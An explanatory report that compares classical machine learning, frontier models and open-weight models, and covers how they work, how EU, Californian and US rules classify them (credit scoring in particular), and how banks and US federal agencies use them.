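# How risk and use differ across frontier, open-weight and classical machine learning systems

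## What are frontier, open-weight and classical systems?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work that would otherwise require human judgement, such as deciding who gets a loan, diagnosing a diseased leaf or writing a program. Most current systems use machine learning, in which engineers run a procedure that derives a model from examples instead of writing out the rules for a task. The resulting models differ enormously, and people rely on a few labels when they argue about the risks.

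Classical machine learning means statistical models fitted to past examples to predict one defined outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. A frontier model is a general-purpose model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. The three labels describe different things (method, capability and availability), so they don't form a single ranking with credit scores at the bottom, downloadable chatbots in the middle and frontier models at the top.

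### Predicting one outcome

A lender can estimate how likely an applicant is to default by fitting a model to records of old loans, each containing facts about the borrower and the outcome. Fitting a model to examples that include the right answer is called supervised learning. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) treat it as the distinguishing feature of task-specific systems, which have an intended task, are trained on data that express that task, and aim to reproduce the known answers well enough to get new cases right too.

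Logistic regression is the plainest version. It first adds up a score, z, from the facts about the applicant. With invented numbers:

z = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 1.5 × (credit utilisation)

Credit utilisation is the share of the available credit that the applicant is already using. The score can be any number, so a second formula squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

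An applicant with two missed payments who uses 90% of the available credit has a score of −3 + 0.8 × 2 + 1.5 × 0.9 = −0.05, which gives a probability of default, p, of about 49%. A third missed payment would raise the score to 0.75 and the probability to about 68%. Each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by the same factor (e^0.8, about 2.2), so analysts find these models easy to explain to a customer or a court.

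The −3, the 0.8 and the 1.5 come from the old loans. A fitting procedure searches for the numbers that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The lender then tests the model on loans left out of the fitting. Comparing its predictions with what happened gives a fairly direct measure of how well the model does its one job.

To turn a probability of default into a decision, the lender needs a cut-off, which the model doesn't supply. An applicant with a 49% probability of default gets the loan if the cut-off is 50%, but not if it is 20%. One way to choose it is to find the probability at which lending breaks even. If a default loses the lender 4,000 and a repaid loan earns 1,000, that is where p × 4,000 = (1 − p) × 1,000, or p = 20%. On those figures, the lender would expect to lose about 1,450 on the applicant at 49%. If the profit on a repaid loan rises, so does the cut-off, and the lender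 approves some people it used to refuse, even though the model hasn't changed.

Logistic regression, however, adds 0.8 for every missed payment whoever the borrower is, unless an analyst builds in an exception. Gradient-boosted trees are more flexible. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no splits (more than one missed payment? utilisation above 80%?) that ends in a number. Boosting fits a small tree, fits another to the remaining errors, and repeats, often for hundreds of rounds, adding up the results. The sum can pick up thresholds and combinations that nobody specified, such as high utilisation mattering only for people who have already missed a payment. But an analyst can no longer understand the model by reading three coefficients.

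Classical systems are not obsolete. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees and neural networks on 3,030 datasets of rows and columns, all at standard settings, and found no overall winner. It also tested TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, on the 1,815 datasets small enough for it. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tuned each method and combined several versions of a model. Under those conditions, the best neural networks matched or beat boosted trees, and pretrained table models like TabPFN did best on small datasets.

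The larger benchmark is not clearly better. Jiang and colleagues used a language model for much of the screening, whereas Erickson and colleagues checked 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51. But the hand-picked set leaves out data that shift over time, as data on a lender's borrowers do. A bank choosing a method would probably still do best to try both.

### Predicting text

A general-purpose language model also begins with prediction, but nobody has to label the examples because the answers are already in the text. The training process hides a word, has the model predict it, and checks the prediction against the hidden word. This is called self-supervised learning.

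In the usual version the developer chops text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict the next one. At each point the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j)

This is the loan formula extended from two outcomes to many thousands. The two models differ in how they compute the score z, which is a sum of three terms in the loan model and the output of a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers or more in a language model. Training slightly adjusts these numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over a vast amount of text. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again.

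The standard explanation for why learning to predict missing words produces more than fluent filler, which Wang and colleagues repeat, is that the task requires some internal representation of what the text is about. Completing "the capital of Mongolia is" requires knowledge of geography, and continuing a half-finished proof requires knowledge of mathematics. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the representation amounts to "meaning". For practical purposes, it is enough that the same representation supports tasks for which nobody trained the model.

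A model fresh from this stage continues text but isn't necessarily helpful. Given a question, it may well produce five more. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further, on examples of good answers and then on people's ratings of its answers, until it behaves like an assistant. Anyone with access to the model's numbers can fine-tune it again for a narrower purpose. Wang and colleagues point out that this requires no knowledge of how the original developer built the model, and that the developer may not know it is happening.

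To turn the loan model into a tenant-screening model, someone has to collect tenant records, define a new outcome and fit the model again more or less from scratch. A general-purpose model gets its task from the prompt, so a user can switch it from assessing loans to screening tenants by typing a different request. The lender could even paste in the loan application and ask for a decision. Wang and colleagues list lending among the existing uses of these models, alongside children's stories, legal drafting and code. In their scheme, a version that the lender had fine-tuned to predict defaults would still count as general-purpose, because it runs on the same broad representation.

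The flexibility makes testing much harder. Unlike the loan model, a chatbot has no single target or known range of inputs, so evaluators rely on sets of questions meant to measure "reasoning" or "language understanding". Wang and colleagues call the link between such scores and performance on real tasks "quite tenuous".

### Who holds the weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. The loan model has three weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Kimi uses only about 104 billion of them at a time because its "mixture of experts" design saves computation by sending each piece of text through a small part of the network. In both cases the weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it.

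With a closed model, the developer keeps the file. Users send requests over the internet to the developer's computers, or a cloud partner's, which run the model and return an answer. The developer can therefore filter, log or refuse any request. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, used this control when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, in June 2026. In Fable, separate classifiers watch for requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted, and only approved organisations can use it. Anthropic later suspended access to both and then restored it. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the suspension followed a government directive.

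In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) define an open-weight model as one whose parameters, or weights, the public can download. They stress that release is irreversible. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back, because the copies are already on other people's machines. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself.

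Some open-weight models are too large for most people to run at home, even though anyone can download them. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a note on his software blog, put the previous Kimi model at 1.56 terabytes. Running a model that size takes substantial hardware and expertise. Most people who want one will rent it from a hosting company, and Willison counted seven providers already offering that Kimi model through a single marketplace. Daily use is much like using a closed model, except that a customer who dislikes one host's rules can switch to another or buy the hardware.

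Smaller open-weight models need much less hardware. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared the best models that could run on each level of hardware. On a widely used index, the best model for one server scored ten points below the top score, and the best for a single graphics chip scored twenty-three points below it.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. In software, open source means that others can get the source code. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) defines open-weight models as those whose trained weights anyone can download and run, and open-source models as those also released with their training data and code, so that others can replicate or study the work. Lambert puts Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi in the first group, OLMo and Pythia in the second, and Nvidia's Nemotron models in between,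 since Nvidia releases much of the data but not all of it.

Full openness is rare. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source AI. But a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

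Licences can also restrict the use of open-weight models. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 require any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. To its credit, as Willison notes, Moonshot uses the term "open weight" rather than "open source".

### Three questions, not one scale

The terms "classical", "frontier" and "open-weight" describe different properties, and knowing one tells you little about the other two. "Classical" mostly means that a system does a single task. "Frontier" refers to how capable a general-purpose model is compared with others that exist at the time. "Open-weight" refers to who has a copy of the model's weights.

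| System | How many tasks? | How capable? | Who holds the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression credit score | One | Useful for one prediction | The lender or its supplier |
| TabPFN | Prediction on small tables of many kinds | Very strong on small tables, no use elsewhere | Anyone |
| Protein language models | A family of protein problems | Strong within that field | Varies by model |
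| GPT-6.2 Sol | Many | Below its developer's best | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Many | Near the frontier | Anyone |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Many | At the frontier | Anthropic |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest example of why frontier, open-weight and classical systems don't fit a simple ranking. It is very large and nearly as capable as the best existing models, yet anyone can download its weights. The open-weight category also includes small chatbots that hobbyists run on laptops.

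Conversely, a closed model need not be a frontier one, and GPT-6.2 Sol is an example. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's frontier model and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Sol costs developers $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a quarter of Astra's price (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). That suggests Sol is considerably smaller, although price is only indirect evidence of size.

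Scientific models fit these categories worst of all. A protein language model learns from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, so it isn't classical, but it isn't general-purpose either, because it can't do unrelated tasks such as drafting an email. General-purpose models can also do some of the work of specialised ones, and can even build them. Anthropic tested its general-purpose Mythos-class models on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and they beat dedicated protein models without any training for the task. In another project, Mythos 5 spent over a week, mostly unsupervised, designing and training a small specialised model that matches cells with the same role across distantly related species. That model outperformed one recently published in *Science* that was a hundred times its size.

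*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on 3 December 2026 using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 was the top closed model with a score of 368. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one model with two sets of safeguards, the same arrangement as in June. Fable 5.2's main closed rivals are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, about three months behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323.

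Whether a model three months behind the leading ones still counts as "frontier" is a matter of judgment. Tse and colleagues think it can, and wrote their framework for open-weight models that approach or match the best. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, on a different index from the same firm, Kimi's October score was slightly above those of the Claude Fable, GPT Astra and Gemini models of the day and below only that of Claude Opus 5.5. These rankings cover only models that the public can use. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real frontier is more advanced than any public index can show.

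## How do policymakers and critics sort AI systems?

People can disagree about whether a model three months behind the leaders is "frontier", but a law needs a clear line because companies on one side of it have duties that the others don't. Legislators can rarely measure what worries them, such as the damage a model could do, so they base the law on something easier to check and hope that it tracks the risk. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, calls it "governance misspecification" when the two don't match. One example is the US export controls of the 1990s, which applied to computers above a set speed that officials had to change six times in a decade as computers got faster.

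The main laws now sort AI systems by their purpose, the computation used to train them, or their developer's revenue, and none uses who holds the weights as its starting point.

### Sorting by use

The most general scheme is the *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022), published by an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries. It has five headings: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. Under each heading, an analyst answers questions such as whether people can opt out of the system, which industry uses it, and whether the model learned from data or follows rules that experts wrote.

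The loan model from the previous section is easy to classify with the OECD framework. It affects consumers who can't really opt out, is used in finance, takes in structured records, learned its weights from data and makes forecasts. The OECD tried the framework on a credit-scoring system and on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. GPT-3 is much harder to classify because most of the answers under the first two headings depend on what somebody builds with it. Outside users who tested the framework for the OECD classified specific applications more consistently than generic systems. The framework produces no overall grade, so a regulator still has to decide which answers matter.

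The European Union's AI Act (2024) sorts AI mainly by purpose, at least in one half of the law. The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had only the risk categories. The Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

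A system can be classified as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do. It can also be classified as high-risk if its intended purpose appears on the list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. For these uses, intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant", according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Neither the size of the model nor having a human sign off every decision affects the classification, although a provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory work if the system doesn't profile people.

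Credit scoring shows how fine these distinctions can be. A system that scores individuals for a mortgage is high-risk, but one that scores only companies isn't. Neither is one used only for premium credit cards or holiday loans, which the Commission doesn't regard as essential. Software that sets the price of a loan isn't high-risk unless it also assesses the borrower, and there is an exception for fraud detection. A bank could therefore use the same formula for two groups of applicants and have a high-risk system for only one of them.

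The intended purpose of a chatbot is harder to determine. Under the European Commission's draft, it depends on everything the provider publishes, from the terms of service to the advertising. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and classify the system as high-risk. A provider can't avoid this by forbidding use in hiring decisions in its terms of service if its advertisements show a recruiter using the product.

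The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) represents large banks, which mostly buy such systems instead of building them. In its *Consultation Response* (2026), AFME calls this approach "classification by capability" and argues that a provider's silence about a use does not prove that it intended the use. It wants evidence that the provider promotes the high-risk use. AFME has a point about the wording, since the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends. But a company that sells an assistant for everything does intend customers to use it for almost everything, and AFME's rule would reward vague marketing.

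Agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, raise a related problem because one agent may call on several other systems. The Commission would treat linked systems as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. AFME describes an agent that collects an applicant's documents, notes what is missing and drafts a credit memo for a human to review, without scoring anyone or recommending an answer. AFME would not classify this agent as high-risk. That seems right for the document collection but less obvious for the memo, since the draft determines what the loan officer reads first.

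The US government has a similar test for its own agencies. Under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Effects on access to credit, housing, employment and government services all count. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so a private bank's scorecard is outside the test, but the same scorecard would probably be high-impact at an agency that lends to farmers. The budget office also specified that having few parameters or little training data does not make a system too simple to count as AI.

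These labels don't mean the same thing everywhere. South Korea's AI Basic Act also has a "high-impact" category, which covers AI in sectors such as health care, energy and hiring (Shimabukuro, 2026). In the EU's Act, "high-impact capabilities" refers to the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models, regardless of sector.

### Sorting by compute and revenue

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this definition is vague, the Commission added a rule of thumb in guidelines issued in July 2025. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (individual additions or multiplications) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, even if its training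 took ten times as many operations, because it performs only one task.

The Act singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, though the developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results or its number of business users.

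California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (the statute's term for a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The statute also sorts companies, placing heavier duties on "large frontier developers", defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's legislators first used a training cost of $100 million as the threshold in their RAISE Act, then switched to California's revenue figure.

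A common estimate of training computation shows where real models fall:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights in use for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1, an open-weight family from 2024. The largest version has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25. That is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. The smallest version has 8 billion weights and runs on a good laptop. Its training computation was about 7 × 10^23, which makes it a general-purpose model under the Commission's rule of thumb but is only about a fourteenth of the amount that would trigger the presumption of systemic risk.

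By the same formula, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which uses about 104 billion weights at a time, would reach 10^25 operations if trained on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly the number Meta used in 2024. It would need about 160 trillion to reach 10^26. The best open-weight model could therefore well be a systemic-risk model under EU law without being a frontier model under California law. Outsiders can't easily be sure, because the formula leaves out reinforcement learning and developers often don't publish their totals. None of the laws counts the computation used to run a model after training, so a model's total is the same whether it works on a problem for a week or answers in a second.

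Publishing a model's weights doesn't change which of these categories it falls into. The EU exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but Shimabukuro notes that this exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

### Is a credit score AI?

The EU AI Act's rules on credit scoring apply only to scoring tools that count as AI systems. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions.

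The word "infers" has caused most of the disagreement over the EU's definition of an AI system. In the *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), the European Banking Federation and other financial lobbies stressed that lenders produce most credit scores with simple statistics, including logistic regression and decision trees, and asked lawmakers not to disrupt them. The Commission had to write guidelines on the definition, but Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that a dispute between its departments over logistic regression had delayed publication.

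The European Commission published its guidelines in February 2025, and the formal version of July, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), left the disputed passages unchanged. Paragraphs 42 to 51 exclude several kinds of software from the definition. Some of the exclusions are uncontroversial, such as spreadsheets, database searches and chess programs that follow fixed rules, but two could matter to a lender.

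Paragraph 42 excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission reasons that such systems can infer but don't go beyond "basic data processing", and suggests that many years of established use may be a sign of this. Lenders have used logistic regression for decades, so a bank could read the paragraph as exempting its credit scorecard.

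The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) rejected that reading within days. It argued in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that regression is out of scope only in the context of improving optimisation. The Commission's examples support this, since they include a satellite network that allocates bandwidth and machine learning that speeds up a physical simulation of clouds. Paragraph 45 contrasts this sort of tuning with adjustments to a system's "decision making models". ICCL puts a regression that helps decide who receives public benefits in the second category, and therefore inside the law. Shrishak, an ICCL fellow, made the same case in *EU's AI Act* (2025) and added that national regulators are free to depart from the Commission's view.

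The other exclusion, in paragraph 49, is for "simple prediction systems". The Commission's examples are nearly all averages, such as using last week's mean temperature to predict tomorrow's. If 8% of a lender's old loans ended in default, a program that gave every new applicant an 8% chance of default would clearly be the kind of system the Commission means. The loan model does more than that, since its estimate changes with each applicant's record.

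But the wording of paragraph 49 is much broader than its examples. It excludes any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", and logistic regression is one of the most basic statistical learning methods. Read literally, the paragraph would even exclude a neural network that predicted defaults no better than a regression, but not one that did slightly better, a distinction that was probably unintended.

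ICCL has the stronger argument. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission counts supervised learning as an AI technique, and the loan model clearly uses it. The guidelines also define basic data processing as work that involves no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage, and fitting a regression is learning in the normal sense of the word. Still, the Commission chose not to say that credit scores are covered whatever the method.

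In July 2026 the banking group AFME repeated that static logistic regression should not count as AI because it is deterministic, doesn't adapt, uses hand-picked variables, is easy to explain and remains under full human control. Several of these reasons conflict with the Commission's guidelines. Adaptation after deployment is optional under the definition, and a system has enough autonomy if it produces an output by itself, even when a person typed in the inputs. Ease of explanation is a more persuasive reason, but it supports lighter rules rather than a different reading of the definition. AFME seems to recognize this, since it asks as a fallback that such models at least not be classed as high-risk.

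No later guidance has settled the matter. The Commission's draft of May 2026 refers to the 2025 guidelines for the meaning of "AI system", and its worked examples of credit scoring don't mention any statistical technique. AFME cites an opinion of the European Central Bank, but no court judgment, to support its position on regression. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding answer, and that may take a while because the duties for the uses listed in Annex III don't apply until 2 December 2027.

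### What governance documents cover

Most policy documents don't make fine distinctions between kinds of AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* used a language model to classify more than 1,000 laws, standards and proposals from an archive at Georgetown University. The project also checks each document for ten technical terms. In an earlier version of the results, documents mostly referred to "AI systems" and "AI models" in general. They also often mentioned "task-specific", "predictive" and "generative" AI, but put less emphasis on frontier and closed systems. According to Shimabukuro's summary, the project's April 2026 update found only limited attention to frontier, foundation and open-weight models.

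This evidence is mainly about the United States, since most of the documents are American and federal. Many are proposals that never became law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that its language model tends to mark topics as covered when a document merely uses governance vocabulary. If the same bias affects the technical terms, frontier models get even less attention than the map suggests.

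Coverage scores also don't measure legal force. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which reuses the project's scores for risks and industries, explains that a document has "good coverage" of a subject if it refers to the subject clearly and specifically and describes it in at least several sentences. A short, binding statute could therefore score lower than a long report with no legal force. A law about "AI systems" applies to frontier models even if it doesn't mention them, so a missing term isn't necessarily a gap in the law.

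### How critics divide the field

Critics of AI sort systems differently, largely so that people do not judge one kind by the reputation of another. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate predictive AI from generative AI. They use "predictive AI" for systems that forecast what people will do, such as repay a loan, commit another crime or do well in a job, so that institutions can make decisions about them. Generative AI produces text, images or code. They compare the word "AI" to "vehicle" in a language with no separate words for bicycles, cars and spacecraft, where people could not argue sensibly about how fast vehicles go.

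Narayanan and Kapoor argue that software for predicting crime or job performance has mostly not improved, although people who see chatbots improving assume that it has. They think it may never improve much, because people's futures depend on accidents and choices that no dataset contains.

The split between generative and predictive AI mixes a kind of technology with a kind of use. An employer who asks a chatbot to rank a hundred CVs is using generative technology to make predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies fully to that ranking, but someone who has learned that generative AI is the kind that works may not notice. The predictive category is also very broad. A lender can check thousands of predictions against actual repayments, whereas a company that scores job interviews may never learn how the rejected candidates would have done. Even a weak prediction may be worth using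 if it is more accurate than a loan officer's guess.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) first ask whether a product works at all. They sort failures into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication. All four could happen in lending. A start-up might try to read honesty from applicants' faces, which can't be done. A bank might train a suitable type of model on badly labelled records. A good model might fail after deployment when a recession changes who defaults, and a salesperson might promise a level of accuracy that nobody has measured.

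Raji and colleagues criticize the habit of debating an AI system's ethics before checking whether it works. A debate about whether an accurate hiring algorithm would be fair accepts the vendor's most doubtful claim, that the algorithm is accurate. This criticism holds up well for classical systems, which can be tested against a defined outcome. It is less useful for a general-purpose model, which has no single function to fail at, and it doesn't help with misuse, since a model that helps a stranger break into a hospital's network is working. Raji and colleagues don't claim that working systems are safe, but a regulator who relied only on their categories would miss most of what worries people about frontier models.

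In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies, and that it suggests a mind where there is only automation. They recommend naming the task instead: automated decision making, classification, recommendation, transcription and translation, or the generation of text and images. When someone says "the agency automated its benefit decisions", it is natural to ask who chose to do that and what happens to people whose cases are decided wrongly.

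Some evidence suggests that the wording affects policy. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* describes research showing that AI researchers tend to define AI by technical function, while policymakers more often define it by its likeness to human performance. The policymakers' definition may steer policy towards future threats. The review adds that courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what specialists meant.

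Bender and Hanna's advice makes sentences about credit scores and benefit decisions clearer and has no drawback there. It works badly for the newest models, because a single set of weights can now do every task on their list. Mythos 5 built its specialised biology model by generating text. "Generating text" describes the mechanism accurately but is almost useless for working out what the system could do next.

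### Three systems under the legal schemes

The credit scorecard below is a logistic regression that a private lender uses to score individuals. The laptop model is the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. The frontier agent is a product like Claude Fable 5.2 that a company with billions of dollars in revenue sells as a service. The entries for its training computation are inferences.

| Scheme | Credit scorecard | Small open-weight model on a laptop | Closed frontier agent |
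|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Easy to place: forecasting, in finance, with large effects on consumers | Hard to place until someone gives it a job | Hard to place, because it has many jobs at once |
| EU definition of an AI system | Disputed; probably yes | Yes, once software around the model makes it usable | Yes |
| EU high-risk use | Yes for ordinary loans and mortgages, if it is an AI system | Depends on the purpose of the product built on it | Depends on the purpose; under the 2026 draft, yes if the provider markets it for everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses |
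| EU general-purpose model (rule of thumb: above 10^23 operations) | No | Yes, at about 7 × 10^23 | Yes |
| EU systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | No | No, unless the Commission designates it | Almost certainly |
| California frontier model (above 10^26 operations) | No | No | Very likely |
| California large frontier developer (revenue above $500 million) | No, because the lender hasn't trained a frontier model | Depends on the developer's revenue and its other models | Yes, if the model is above 10^26 |
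| US federal "high-impact" use | No; yes if a federal agency based loan decisions on it | Only if an agency bases significant decisions on it | Only if an agency bases significant decisions on it |

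## Who uses each kind of system, and for what?

Under most of these laws, the duties that apply to a system depend at least partly on what people use it for. But usage figures are hard to compare because surveys count firms, government inventories count projects and chatbot studies count messages. Finance is the best place to start because one survey asked the same firms about classical machine learning, generative AI and agents.

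### Finance

For the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), researchers surveyed 352 financial firms and 130 regulators between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms, 203 were fintechs (newer companies built around technology) and 149 were traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. These are the shares that were at least piloting each kind of system:

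| Kind of system | Fintechs | Traditional institutions | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical machine learning, including deep learning | 76% | 73% | 53% |
| Generative AI | 69% | 75% | 52% |
| Agents | 57% | 45% | 28% |

Generative AI has caught up with classical methods in a few years without replacing them. Among traditional institutions, it leads by only three firms (110 to 107), a difference too small to read much into. Even in a random sample of this size, each of these figures could be off by seven or eight percentage points.

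The sample wasn't random, either. Firms volunteered and described their own progress, and those keen on AI were probably more likely to answer. Small firms are over-represented (37% have 50 or fewer employees), and 58% of the firms are in emerging and developing economies. A firm with one pilot also counts the same as a firm that relies on AI everywhere.

The Cambridge team included deep learning in the "classical" row, so a bank that reads documents with a large neural network is counted together with one that uses a three-variable scorecard. Respondents may not have known the technical terms well. Fewer of them reported using supervised learning than generative AI or agents, even though the team defines classical machine learning as supervised learning. A firm that buys a fraud score from a supplier may not know how the score is produced.

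Firms mostly use AI for internal work. At least 75% of surveyed firms were piloting or using it for process automation, data visualisation and software engineering, and 74% for customer support. Fewer did so for fraud detection (57%) and credit risk (54%), where classical models have traditionally been used. The survey doesn't show which kind of system firms use for each task, but language models are the obvious choice for software engineering and customer support.

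*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank of England ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, came out on 26 October. It put AI adoption at 86%, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. The 2024 edition had put adoption at 75%, up from 58% in 2022. That edition also counted individual uses of AI and found that only 17% of them ran on foundation (general-purpose) models, so a bank with a chatbot may still do most of its automated work with older methods.

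About 80% of firms in a British survey from July 2026 had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the *Financial Times*. Fewer than one firm in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. The 80% is far above Cambridge's figures, but the British survey ran at least six months later, and only about 100 firms completed it. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) notes that it was also voluntary.

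### The US government

American federal agencies must publish lists of their AI projects, which the White House budget office (OMB) combines into one inventory. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries. It leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most basic research, and it includes planned and retired projects. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts only 1,040 entries marked as deployed.

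Published accounts disagree about how fast the inventory grew. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives 105%. The two agree on the 2025 total but start from different totals for 2024:

3,611 / 2,133 = 1.69, or growth of 69%

3,611 / 1,757 = 2.06, or growth of about 105%

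The lower starting figure matches the first count for 2024. Martorana, then the government's chief information officer, reported more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies in January 2025 (*AI in Action*). That count was incomplete because the departments of Transportation and Education, among others, had yet to be added (BABL AI, *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*). The later file had 2,133 entries (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026, *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*), so 69% is the better figure.

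Even 69% overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed its reporting, not its use of AI (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51%.

Sources also disagree on the number of agencies. Brookings and AI Analytics both count 41, which is the number with individual entries in the main file. Government Executive counts 56 but doesn't explain its figure. It probably includes agencies that reported no AI at all or submitted only OMB's separate form on everyday commercial AI, such as tools that summarise documents. Das and colleagues found 45 agencies in the file for that form.

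For 2025, OMB added a field called "AI classification", in which agencies choose from a list that includes classical machine learning, generative AI, computer vision and agentic AI. Das and colleagues break the answers down by subject but give no overall split. Classical machine learning accounts for 70% of entries in science and just over half in cybersecurity and in energy and environment. Generative AI accounts for 58% of entries in both IT and human resources. Computer vision is most common in health and law enforcement, at about a quarter of entries in each.

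Science is the largest subject, with 758 entries, of which about 530 are classical machine learning. NASA's new research projects probably account for many of them. Generative AI's share has been growing, at least in the earlier data. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, counted 32 generative uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024, an increase from about 6% to 25% of those agencies' entries.

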